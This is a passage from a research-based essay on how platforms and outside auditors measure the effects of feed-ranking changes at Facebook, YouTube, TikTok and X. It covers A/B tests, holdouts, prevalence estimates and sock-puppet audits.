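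Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline and graphic made it look as if Facebook had singled out the angry emoji, when love, haha, wow and sad had the same weight, and that the article mentioned Facebook's corrections only near the end. Both points are fair, although Techdirt wrongly wrote in its own version that Facebook cut only anger's weight to 4 in 2018. The Post's own figures support the criticism. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three actions. That share understates anger's effect on individual posts, because angry reactions were concentrated on the kinds of content that Facebook was trying to hold back.

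The leaked documents are good evidence of what employees measured, proposed and feared, but weaker evidence of what the ranking did to society. Gizmodo called the documents fragmented and withheld two parts of a series on the MSI metric because those parts contained sensitive information. Press accounts also differ in places. Hagey and Horwitz give event replies 5 or 30 points, while Metz gives them 15. Hagey and Horwitz also report that time on Facebook fell, but according to a later internal note quoted by Metz, time spent viewing the feed rose.

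The Polish case shows how hard it is to check such claims from outside. The Washington Post asked Dominik Batorski, whose company Sotrender analyses social media, to examine the parties' official pages (article republished in Stars and Stripes, 2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, as the parties had said. But the opposition party Civic Platform had apparently turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook had not named the party that reported 80% negative posts, and much of the campaigning took place on unofficial pages. The results therefore do not refute that party's account, but they do show that the ranking change cannot explain everything the parties did.

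A larger study, *Are Campaigns Getting Uglier, and Who Is to Blame?* (Klinger, Koc-Michalska and Russmann, 2023), compared 14,293 party posts from 12 countries during the 2014 and 2019 European election campaigns. Parties posted more negative messages in 2019, and negative messages drew more engagement than others. Because the study covers only two campaigns five years apart, it also can't separate the effect of MSI from that of the 2015 migration crisis or other events in between.

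Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, examined posts from a sample of the Pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They conclude that the 2018 change sharply raised the political share of posts by reducing non-political ones. Their data include what those Pages and groups published but not how Facebook ranked it, so the study is better evidence about the supply of posts than about what people saw.

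*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 US news organisations with 21 Pages unrelated to news, such as shops and sports leagues, over nine years. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other Pages rose. That drop was far larger than the changes around 2018, so the 2018 feed change, though the most famous, probably did not affect news the most.

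Even a sharp jump in interactions can be hard to trace to a particular ranking change. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied more than a thousand local party pages in the United States. Near the end of 2018, Republican pages began getting far more interactions than Democratic ones, and in the first half of 2019 their total shares doubled relative to the Democrats'. The researchers found no such shift on other platforms and think Facebook's ranking may have caused it. But Facebook had launched MSI in January 2018, almost a year before the jump, and had since adjusted the weights without publishing them. Outsiders could estimate when interactions changed but could not check that date against changes in the weights.

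## How the companies monitored their own systems

Facebook's staff had the record of weight changes that outside researchers lacked, and they could also run experiments. Large platforms do this constantly, using A/B tests for single changes and holdouts for many changes together. These experiments can show what caused a problem, but only if someone thought to test the change responsible. Platforms also measure the feed as a whole, for example by estimating how often people see harmful posts. This can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, but it doesn't identify the cause.

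### Tests of single changes

A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and most end within two weeks. The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

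The companies mainly want to know about long-term effects, such as whether people will still use the app in six months, which such short tests can't measure directly. They therefore measure a change's effect on clicks, comments and return visits over a week or two, and extrapolate. The extrapolation usually gets the direction of the long-term effect right. The experts agreed that a short-run gain seldom turns into a long-run loss, or the reverse, and they suspected that published accounts exaggerate such reversals because they make better stories. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that 95% would have led to the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers looked for tests whose results were statistically significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none.

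This evidence has gaps. Two months is still short if harm takes years to build up. Teams also stop tests that are going badly, so nobody learns what those changes would have done later. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The results mostly concern product use and revenue, so they don't show that short tests are good at detecting harm to users.

The known reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook ran an experiment called the minimal integrity holdout, in which a random group of users got a ranking with fewer of the terms that push down low-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) made the most difference. YouTube did the opposite and lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style.

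| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms for some users | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month, and most other activity up too | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |

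In all three cases, a manager who looked only at the early figures would have chosen the lower-quality product. Reversals may be rare among all tests, but they seem more common among the changes companies make to protect users. But the public evidence for the Facebook result is thin. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes the two-year finding from a book by Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the leaked documents, and gives no figure for the size of the drop.

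A likely explanation is that people click on bad content immediately but lose trust in a product slowly. Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. Those users put more effort into refining their searches at first, then gradually came back less often. Even if a company understands this, its staff may struggle to act on it. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that it was hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics would be good in two years.

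The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. In a test at Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a more misleading case on Microsoft's msn.com homepage, where a button for the Mail app replaced the button for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the gain on the button shrank quickly day by day, and the team concluded that confused users had been clicking on it hoping to reach their usual page. The team stopped the test early.

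Other effects grow with time. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users, Sigerson and colleagues report. If the effect builds up along a smooth exponential curve, the share visible after 14 days is

1 − 0.5^(14/30) ≈ 28%

A two-week test would then miss almost three quarters of the effect, and a small loss of users could easily disappear in the noise.

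A test can give the wrong result even when a company measures exactly the outcome it cares about. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) presents a mathematical model with a large group of users who receive good recommendations and a smaller group who receive poor ones. A new algorithm improves quality by 75% for the smaller group and lowers it by 6.25% for the larger one. Fewer users leave at first, because the improvement quickly keeps people in the smaller group, while the effect of the slight decline in the larger group takes longer to show. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period but ends up about 3.5% below it. Ma chose these numbers to show that the problem is possible, so they are not evidence of how common it is.

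### Holdouts and the sum of many launches

To measure the combined effect of a year of changes, a company can keep a random 1% of users on January's features and rules while everyone else receives each new launch, then compare the two groups in December. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies use such comparisons to set goals for teams, typically over 6 to 12 months, whereas tests that decide a single launch typically run for one or two weeks.

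The total is often much smaller than the launch tests would suggest. Suppose a team makes 20 launches in a year, and each raised engagement by 0.5% in its own A/B test. Simple addition gives a gain of 10%, but the holdout shows 2%. The difference could arise like this:

| | Gain per launch | Gain from 20 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in the A/B tests | 0.50% | 10% |
| After removing luck | 0.25% | 5% |
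| After the novelty wears off | 0.15% | 3% |
| After allowing for overlap between launches | 0.10% | 2% |

Luck inflates the measured gains because teams launch the changes that tested well. If 10,000 changes had no effect, about 250 would still look like improvements at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the example, the true effects of the team's ideas vary around zero about as much as the measurement error does, so on average half of each measured gain is luck. Novelty then wears off, as it did with Pinterest's badges. Finally, launches draw on the same free time. If one change leads a user to spend her last spare ten minutes on the app, the next change can't add the same ten minutes.

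The holdout measures the combined effect of the launches but not the contribution of each one, so one harmful change could go unnoticed among 19 good ones. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem, since teams also keep revising the features they are testing.

A holdout also doesn't keep the group's feed fixed. The company can keep January's rules for the group, but if it retrains the group's ranking model on new data, the model will learn from everyone else's behaviour, including their reactions to the new features. If the company stops retraining the model, the model becomes stale, and a comparison in December will partly measure its age. Holdouts are therefore much better at measuring the changes engineers make by hand than the gradual changes that come from retraining.

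Holdouts also miss any effect that reaches both groups. After the MSI change, for example, some publishers and political parties said they had adapted their posts to the new ranking. Users in a holdout would have kept the old ranking but still seen the adapted posts. Suppose angry posts made up 10% of feeds before a change. A year later they make up 18% of feeds under the new ranking and 15% in the holdout, because publishers now write more of them. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 3 percentage points, although the change may have caused the full 8-point rise.

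Cunningham and colleagues note the same limit in experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed, in some cases for years. These experiments measured the effects on those users but not on their friends or the people who write the posts. A company could get closer to the full effect by changing the ranking for a whole country and comparing it with similar countries. But it would then have only a few countries to compare instead of millions of users, and an election in one of them could distort the result.

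### Measuring the state of the feed

Companies also need measurements that don't depend on comparing two groups. The best known is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the main figures that companies use as goals. To estimate it, a company draws a random sample of views and asks trained reviewers to label the content:

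prevalence = harmful views in the sample ÷ all views in the sample

The company must sample views rather than posts, because a harmful post that a million people saw matters more than one that nobody saw. If reviewers find 5 harmful views in a sample of 10,000, the estimated share of harmful views is 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.12%.

This makes small samples poor at detecting change. A rise from 5 harmful views in one sample to 10 in the next is weak evidence that prevalence has increased, because even with no change, 15 harmful views would split at least that unevenly between the two samples about 30% of the time. With a million labelled views and 500 harmful ones, the interval would shrink to between about 0.046% and 0.055%, and the company would easily notice a doubling. The company can reduce the labelling needed by sampling suspicious views more heavily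 and correcting for this afterwards, but harmful views that its software doesn't flag remain hard to count.

A low average can also hide very bad feeds. Prevalence is 0.05% if every user sees one harmful post in 2,000, and also if one user in 200 has a feed that is 10% harmful and the others see nothing harmful. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to look at how views of harmful posts are spread across users.

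Because prevalence is a share, it can fall while people see more harmful posts. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016. According to 2022 research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users of the ranked feed, but the share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. They therefore saw about a third fewer of these posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67), even though prevalence was higher in their feed.

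Prevalence also depends on how the company defines harm. If the company widens its definition of hate speech, the figure will rise even though the feed has not changed.

User surveys can pick up problems that no rule covers. Some ask about a single post, such as whether it was worth the user's time. Companies show these surveys to a small random sample of users, so the answers don't mainly reflect the people who click and comment most. Facebook also asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis from 2020 found that users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. Clicks and prevalence can't show how users judge the posts that the system distributes most widely.

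Few users answer surveys, so companies train models to predict how the others would have answered and use the predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in actual answers. The predictions may still improve a ranking across millions of posts, but a company that wants to monitor its users' satisfaction should rely on new survey answers.

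Companies also survey people about their experience as a whole. Facebook's 2018 surveys, for example, gave an early warning about MSI. Such surveys are less useful for judging a single change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how many people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure.

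### When Facebook's demotions failed

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes the incident, based on an internal report that the news site obtained. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had found to be repeatedly spreading misinformation. Instead, views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed it.

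During those months the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report called the incident a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", meaning that the protections might not have worked for those views, whether or not the content was harmful. Meta's spokesperson Joe Osborne confirmed the fault but said that it had coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" on five occasions and had no meaningful long-term effect on them. Both descriptions may be accurate. If the affected accounts normally supplied 0.1% of views, a 30% rise would bring them to only 0.13%, which would hardly change an average for the whole feed.

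Facebook's monitoring worked fairly well at first, since staff saw the surge in October 2021, the month the fault began to have a noticeable effect. Finding the cause took much longer. The fault had entered the software in 2019 and lain dormant for about two years, so engineers would not have found it by searching only that month's changes. A holdout begun in January 2021 would probably not have helped either, because the software used by both groups would have had the same fault. And because the surge came and went, the engineers could not treat its disappearance as proof that a repair had worked.

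The public learned of the fault from the leak, almost three weeks after the repair. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that faults are inevitable in such a large system, but asked how people outside the company would even know about them.

### Year-long holdouts and the TikTok test

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wants to make long holdouts compulsory. Its 2025 report, *Better Feeds*, proposes that platforms always run a holdout that exempts some users from design changes for at least 12 months. Companies would publish the aggregate results, and an independent third party would audit the experiment. KGI argues that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, which gives the teams little reason to look for slower effects. A 12-month holdout would have been long enough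 to detect the reversals with YouTube's "trashy" videos and Facebook's notifications. It might have been too short for Facebook's minimal integrity holdout, where the public evidence shows only that the effect reversed between one month and two years.

Publishing results would be a large change. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) note in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. They also warn that a duty to publish could discourage companies from studying their effects on society at all. KGI's proposal partly avoids this problem because a company could not cancel the holdout, but the company could still leave out embarrassing measurements unless the rules specified which ones to include.

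A stronger objection is that a holdout also withholds improvements, including some that protect people. In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful if watched repeatedly, such as videos about sadness or extreme dieting. It did not announce that it was withholding the safeguard from about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that TikTok explained the decision in a confidential review as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

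TikTok wrote that review in March 2023, after journalists had asked about the safety of teenagers. It concerned a 16-year-old boy whom the company had randomly assigned to the control group in January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* (2026), TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the company's rules, and almost 10% did break them. A prevalence figure that covered only rule-breaking videos would have left out most of what was wrong with this feed. TikTok had built the safeguard to interrupt feeds like his, but one user's data cannot show whether it would have prevented his death, and an A/B test estimates only average effects.

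The review recommended that future control groups include less than 1% of users and last seven days, whereas this test had run for up to a year. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. A former leader in its trust and safety team agreed that A/B tests are common but said this control group was too large and should not have included minors. In a US Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal also accept that companies commonly test whether a safeguard works. They object that TikTok wanted to know how much the safeguard would reduce engagement, and that the test included children. They ask TikTok what the test showed about how well the safeguard worked and whether any similar test on minors is still running.

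Whether a safeguard works and what it costs in engagement are questions that need very different numbers of users. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share of users affected and d is the difference that the company wants to detect. With that many users, a test has about an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists. Some invented figures show the contrast:

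| What the company wants to know | Shares to tell apart | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard halve the number of users with very harmful feeds? | 1% and 0.5% | About 5,000 |
| Does it lower daily use by one part in a thousand? | 60% and 59.94% | About 11 million |

Companies can reduce these numbers by accounting for users' past activity, but the difference between them remains enormous. A control group of 15 million is far larger than TikTok would have needed to test whether the safeguard worked. It makes more sense for detecting a very small loss of engagement.

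The seven-day limit and KGI's 12 months cannot both apply to every change. A seven-day test would reveal only about 15% of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily users, based on the curve described earlier. It would also have missed the later benefits of the quality measures at Facebook and YouTube, benefits the companies could use to justify keeping those measures. A reasonable compromise would use long holdouts for ordinary changes, give safety measures to everyone after a short, small test, and leave minors out of any group that goes without protection. Companies could also ask users for consent. Thorburn and colleagues note that academic researchers usually need participants' explicit consent, while platforms rely on their terms of service. But volunteers may differ from other users, which would make the results less representative.

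It would not always be clear which changes count as safety measures. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, for example, it made an ordinary change to a ranking weight, but the change also reduced harmful content. Users in a 12-month holdout would have kept the old weight and seen more harmful posts, unless someone had stopped the experiment early.

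## Outside tests with simulated users on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers outside a platform can open their own accounts, have software operate them, and record what the platform recommends to each one. This is called a sock-puppet audit, after the slang term for a fake online identity. Unlike a holdout on the platform's users, it doesn't require the company's help. In principle, researchers can repeat the audit a year later to see whether the system has changed, though repeating it can be harder than running it the first time.

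### How a sock-puppet audit works

Suppose researchers want to know whether YouTube recommends more 9/11 conspiracy videos to people who have already watched some. They create two accounts with the same age, language and location, and no viewing history. Software plays conspiracy videos on the treated account and neutral videos on the control account, and saves the recommendations each receives. It runs both accounts at the same time so that YouTube has the same stock of videos to choose from. The researchers label the recommended videos and compare the two lists.

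An account can also serve as its own control. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), each account watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory, then 40 that debunked it. It watched each one for up to 30 minutes and saved the recommendations beside it. After every second video it also ran five searches, waiting 20 minutes after each so that one search would not influence the next. In the runs about 9/11, videos promoting misinformation made up 14% of the top recommendations at the start, 43% after the promoting videos and 13% after the debunking ones. A run took about five days, which is probably too short for a change in the supply of 9/11 videos to explain such a swing.

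Two accounts that do the same things still get different recommendations, because YouTube's choices are partly random. In the team's trial runs, identical accounts shared only about 70% of their videos. If a treated and a control account shared 60%, about 30 points of the 40-point difference would be noise and about 10 would be due to the treatment. The team therefore ran ten accounts per topic.

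When researchers compare results from two dates, part of the difference may come from who labelled the videos. Tomlein and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They reached 0.815 among themselves, but only 0.688 with the labels from an earlier audit.

The simulated behaviour also has to look human. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes accounts that watch 25 videos on a chosen topic in one day, wait a day, and then browse for an hour a day for 15 days. Software predicts which videos the simulated user would like. The account skips the rest after one or two seconds, because TikTok might recognise an instant skip as automated or treat a longer pause as interest.

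### YouTube's promise to recommend fewer borderline videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat or making false claims about 9/11. The videos would stay on the site, and a channel's subscribers might still see them recommended. YouTube had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year. It said this one would be gradual, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States, so outsiders knew the purpose of the change but had no single date on which it took effect.

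That June, Google's *our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of such content from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% in the United States. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% drop after more than 30 changes. The June figure counts views and the December figure counts watch time, so they can't be compared directly. The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and excludes recommendations from channels the viewer subscribes to. YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline. WIRED's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* pointed out that nobody could confirm the company's figures without its internal data, which it would not release.

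Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested YouTube's promise from outside the company. They began collecting data in October 2018, three months before the announcement, so they had a baseline that nobody could have collected afterwards. Every day until February 2020, their software opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and saved the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They analysed each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which covered more than 8 million recommendations. A classifier used the titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments to estimate how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory. In a test against human judgement, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

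This test was simpler than an audit with paired accounts. The software never logged in, so it recorded what YouTube recommended to a visitor without a history.

Conspiracy videos reached almost 10% of these recommendations around the end of 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and was briefly down to 3% at the start of June before rising again. That drop of about 70% broadly supports the company's account. Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, since more people see what YouTube recommends next to a popular video. By that measure, conspiracy recommendations in early 2020 were only 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

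Part of the fall may have been the end of a boom, because the share had peaked shortly before YouTube made its promise. But the pattern across channels suggests that YouTube intervened, since a general loss of interest in conspiracy theories would probably not have affected channels so differently. The ten channels with the most conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied more than 20% of the total before that date and less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%.

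The later rebound is harder to explain. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that creators may have learned to get around the new rules, or that YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with automatic ones or relaxed its criteria after users complained or engaged less. Lists of recommended videos would look much the same in all three cases.

Even the date of the change depends on which videos researchers follow. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) cites an Australian report by Suzor on the share of recommendations that went to a group of politically extreme channels. That share dropped from 7.8% in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the next two weeks, well before Faddoul and colleagues saw conspiracy videos decline.

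| Source | What it counted | Dates compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | US watch time of borderline videos from recommendations, excluding subscribed channels | January and autumn 2019 | 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Conspiracy videos as a share of recommendations | Peak around the end of 2018 and June 2019 | About 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | The same share, weighted by views | January 2019 and early 2020 | 40% |
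| Suzor | Share of recommendations going to politically extreme channels | Early and late February 2019 | About 95% |

To look for effects beyond YouTube, Buntain and colleagues projected earlier trends in the sharing of YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit past 25 January and compared them with what people shared. People shared conspiracy videos and the politically extreme channels less than projected. On Reddit, however, they shared more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories. Those channels may have switched to milder material, or YouTube may have filled the empty recommendation slots with the next most similar videos, often from the same channels. Counting only harmful recommendations would miss such a substitution.

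### Repeating a YouTube audit after almost two years

In March 2021 Tomlein and colleagues repeated parts of a mid-2019 audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra. They expected to find less misinformation because of YouTube's promises. Both audits scored each recommended video 1 if it promoted a conspiracy theory, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked one, then averaged the scores. Ten recommendations with three promoting videos, one debunking and six neutral would score 0.2.

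| Topic of the videos watched | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails (chemicals supposedly spread by aircraft) | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Yes, better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Yes, worse |

The average over all topics hardly moved, from −0.07 to −0.04, but some topics changed much more. For vaccines, videos debunking misinformation fell from 29% to 9% of the recommendations, and videos promoting it rose from 1% to 8%. For the moon landing, debunking videos rose from 23% to 40%.

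These results are compatible with YouTube's 70% figure because they start from mid-2019, when most of the fall that Faddoul and colleagues recorded had already happened. A large improvement early in 2019 could have been followed by no further progress by 2021. Faddoul and colleagues also simulated a visitor with no history, while these accounts had just watched dozens of conspiracy videos. The older audit ran each topic only once, so an unusual run could have shifted its baseline.

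Tomlein and colleagues distinguish endogenous changes, which the platform makes to its algorithm or policies, from exogenous ones, such as new videos, news events and changes in what creators do. They found several exogenous influences. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, and a single conspiracy channel had become more active and affected the flat-earth results. In the chemtrails runs, the accounts encountered a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title. Because the song counts as harmless, it could improve the score even if YouTube had not changed how it treats conspiracy theories.

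YouTube later said that it had extended the reduction to every market by March 2021, the month of the repeat audit, and that it aimed to keep views of borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%. It warned that consumption might go up and down as changes took effect. Here too, a rise above the target could come from a weaker algorithm or from an increase in new borderline videos.

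### Repeating TikTok audits after more than three years

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier studies of how users' actions shape TikTok's For You feed, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues. The Boeker and Urman study was more than three and a half years old when the team began running its new accounts in January 2025. Repeating the two studies took about nine person-months of work over five months.

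Much of that time went into repairs. The link to one study's code no longer worked, and the other's code lacked essential parts, which the team had to reconstruct. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages since the earlier study, and it changed them again several times during the new one. About one item in four was now an advertisement, and one in twenty was a livestream. The old script had accounts search for videos about a sports event held in the year of the earlier study, so the team had to choose new interests. TikTok also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the test.

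The team ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked or followed anything. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart. The team compared the feeds by their hashtags, the topic labels that creators attach to videos.

Boeker and Urman found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. This effect was even stronger when accounts watched a video for four times its length, whereas the earlier audits had found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video.

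TikTok may have given more weight to watching, but the difference between the audits could also come from its website or a mistake in the original design. The team used European data protection law to request the data that TikTok held on the accounts. The viewing records matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, so the recommender may never have received those actions. Mosnar and colleagues also found that some earlier scripts played the videos of interest for less time than the others, which could have hidden the effect of watching. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to audit the mobile app instead, which may avoid the problem with the website.

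The choice of metric mattered as well. Suppose one video has the hashtags "cat", "funny" and "pets", and another has "cutecat", "home" and "pets". A strict measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared hashtags by the number of different ones:

1 shared hashtag ÷ 5 different hashtags = 20%

A lenient measure gives a similarity of 100% if even one hashtag matches or contains another. In the location test, accounts in the United States had a strict similarity of 25% to 38% with one another, and most comparisons involving accounts in other countries were roughly ten times lower. On the lenient measure, the corresponding figures were 80–90% and about 65%. Location seems to determine almost the whole feed on the strict measure, but only a modest part of it on the lenient one.

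A third metric was the popularity of the recommended videos, which in theory falls as a feed adapts to one person's tastes. It fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos matching set interests or creators and by 66% for their controls, which suggests that the likes had no effect. But the share of videos with the chosen hashtags eventually rose sharply for accounts that liked such videos.

The noise, meaning the difference between identical accounts, was also hard to measure. Two such accounts had a strict similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit. Mosnar and colleagues take this as a sign that TikTok's recommendations have become more varied, but their own location test casts doubt on that, because its US accounts were about as similar to one another as those in the earlier study.

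### Separating the recommender from the user's choices

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what an account watches when it follows YouTube's recommendations with what a real person with the same history chooses to watch. An audit needs this comparison because a recommender that leads an account to extreme videos has not necessarily made things worse, since the real person might have chosen even more extreme ones.

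They started with the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 people in the United States, collected between October 2021 and December 2022, and selected the histories of 125 YouTube users, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules. They always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, picked one of the sidebar's top 30 at random, or picked one of the homepage's top 15 at random. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

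effect of the user's choices = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos the rule selected

Under all three rules, the recommendations led on average to less partisan videos than the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

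This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube in 2023 was pushing the typical far-right viewer further to the right. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender, because the real users had chosen their videos on YouTube, partly from its suggestions. The accounts also went through months of viewing in two or three days.

The study cannot show whether earlier accounts of radicalisation on YouTube were wrong or whether the company fixed the problem in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that testing this would require recreating YouTube as it was before that year's changes, which they believe is impossible.

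Real histories make the behaviour more realistic, but they limit it to that of people who happened to be in the panel. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide what each account does. They ran 1,120 accounts based on 14 invented people on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Accounts based on the same person followed the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location. On average, these details made little difference to the feed. They seemed to matter for some of the invented people, in different directions, but there were only about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce.

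To use this method for monitoring over several years, researchers would need a fixed copy of the language model. If the provider updates the model, the simulated users will behave differently, and the feed may change for that reason alone.

### Changed videos or a changed algorithm

Two audits at different dates compare two combinations of a ranking system and a stock of videos. With made-up figures for the share of harmful recommendations, the results might look like this:

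| | January's videos | June's videos |
|---|---|---|
| January's ranking system | 10% | Unknown |
| June's ranking system | Unknown | 6% |

The auditors know that the share of harmful recommendations fell by four points, from 10% to 6%. If January's system would have recommended 12% harmful videos from those available in June, the new system halved the share. If it would have recommended 5%, the new system made things slightly worse, and the share fell only because fewer harmful videos were available.

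Outsiders cannot fill in the missing cells without January's system, but they can narrow down the explanations. A sudden change, like the drop that Suzor measured within a month, is harder to attribute to the supply of videos than a slow drift over two years. Frequent audits also help, because creators and events have less time to change the stock of videos between measurements. Tomlein et al. and Mosnar et al. both call for continuing audits instead of single studies. However, the effects of constant retraining may build up too gradually for even weekly audits to show a clear break.

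On some platforms, researchers can also compare the ranked feed with one that the algorithm doesn't rank. Morosini and colleagues compared X's For You feed with its chronological feed of followed accounts over the same days, and found that For You contained more toxic and political posts. If auditors repeated this comparison every month, an increase in angry posts across the platform would tend to raise toxicity in both feeds, while a change in ranking would mainly affect For You. The comparison wouldn't fully separate the two causes, because the ranking also influences what people post and whom they follow.

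Auditors should also publish the recommended videos and their labels, as Tomlein and colleagues did. Mosnar and colleagues could not recalculate the older TikTok results because the original teams had not released the videos their accounts encountered. With that data, a later team could at least apply a new metric to both the old and new results.

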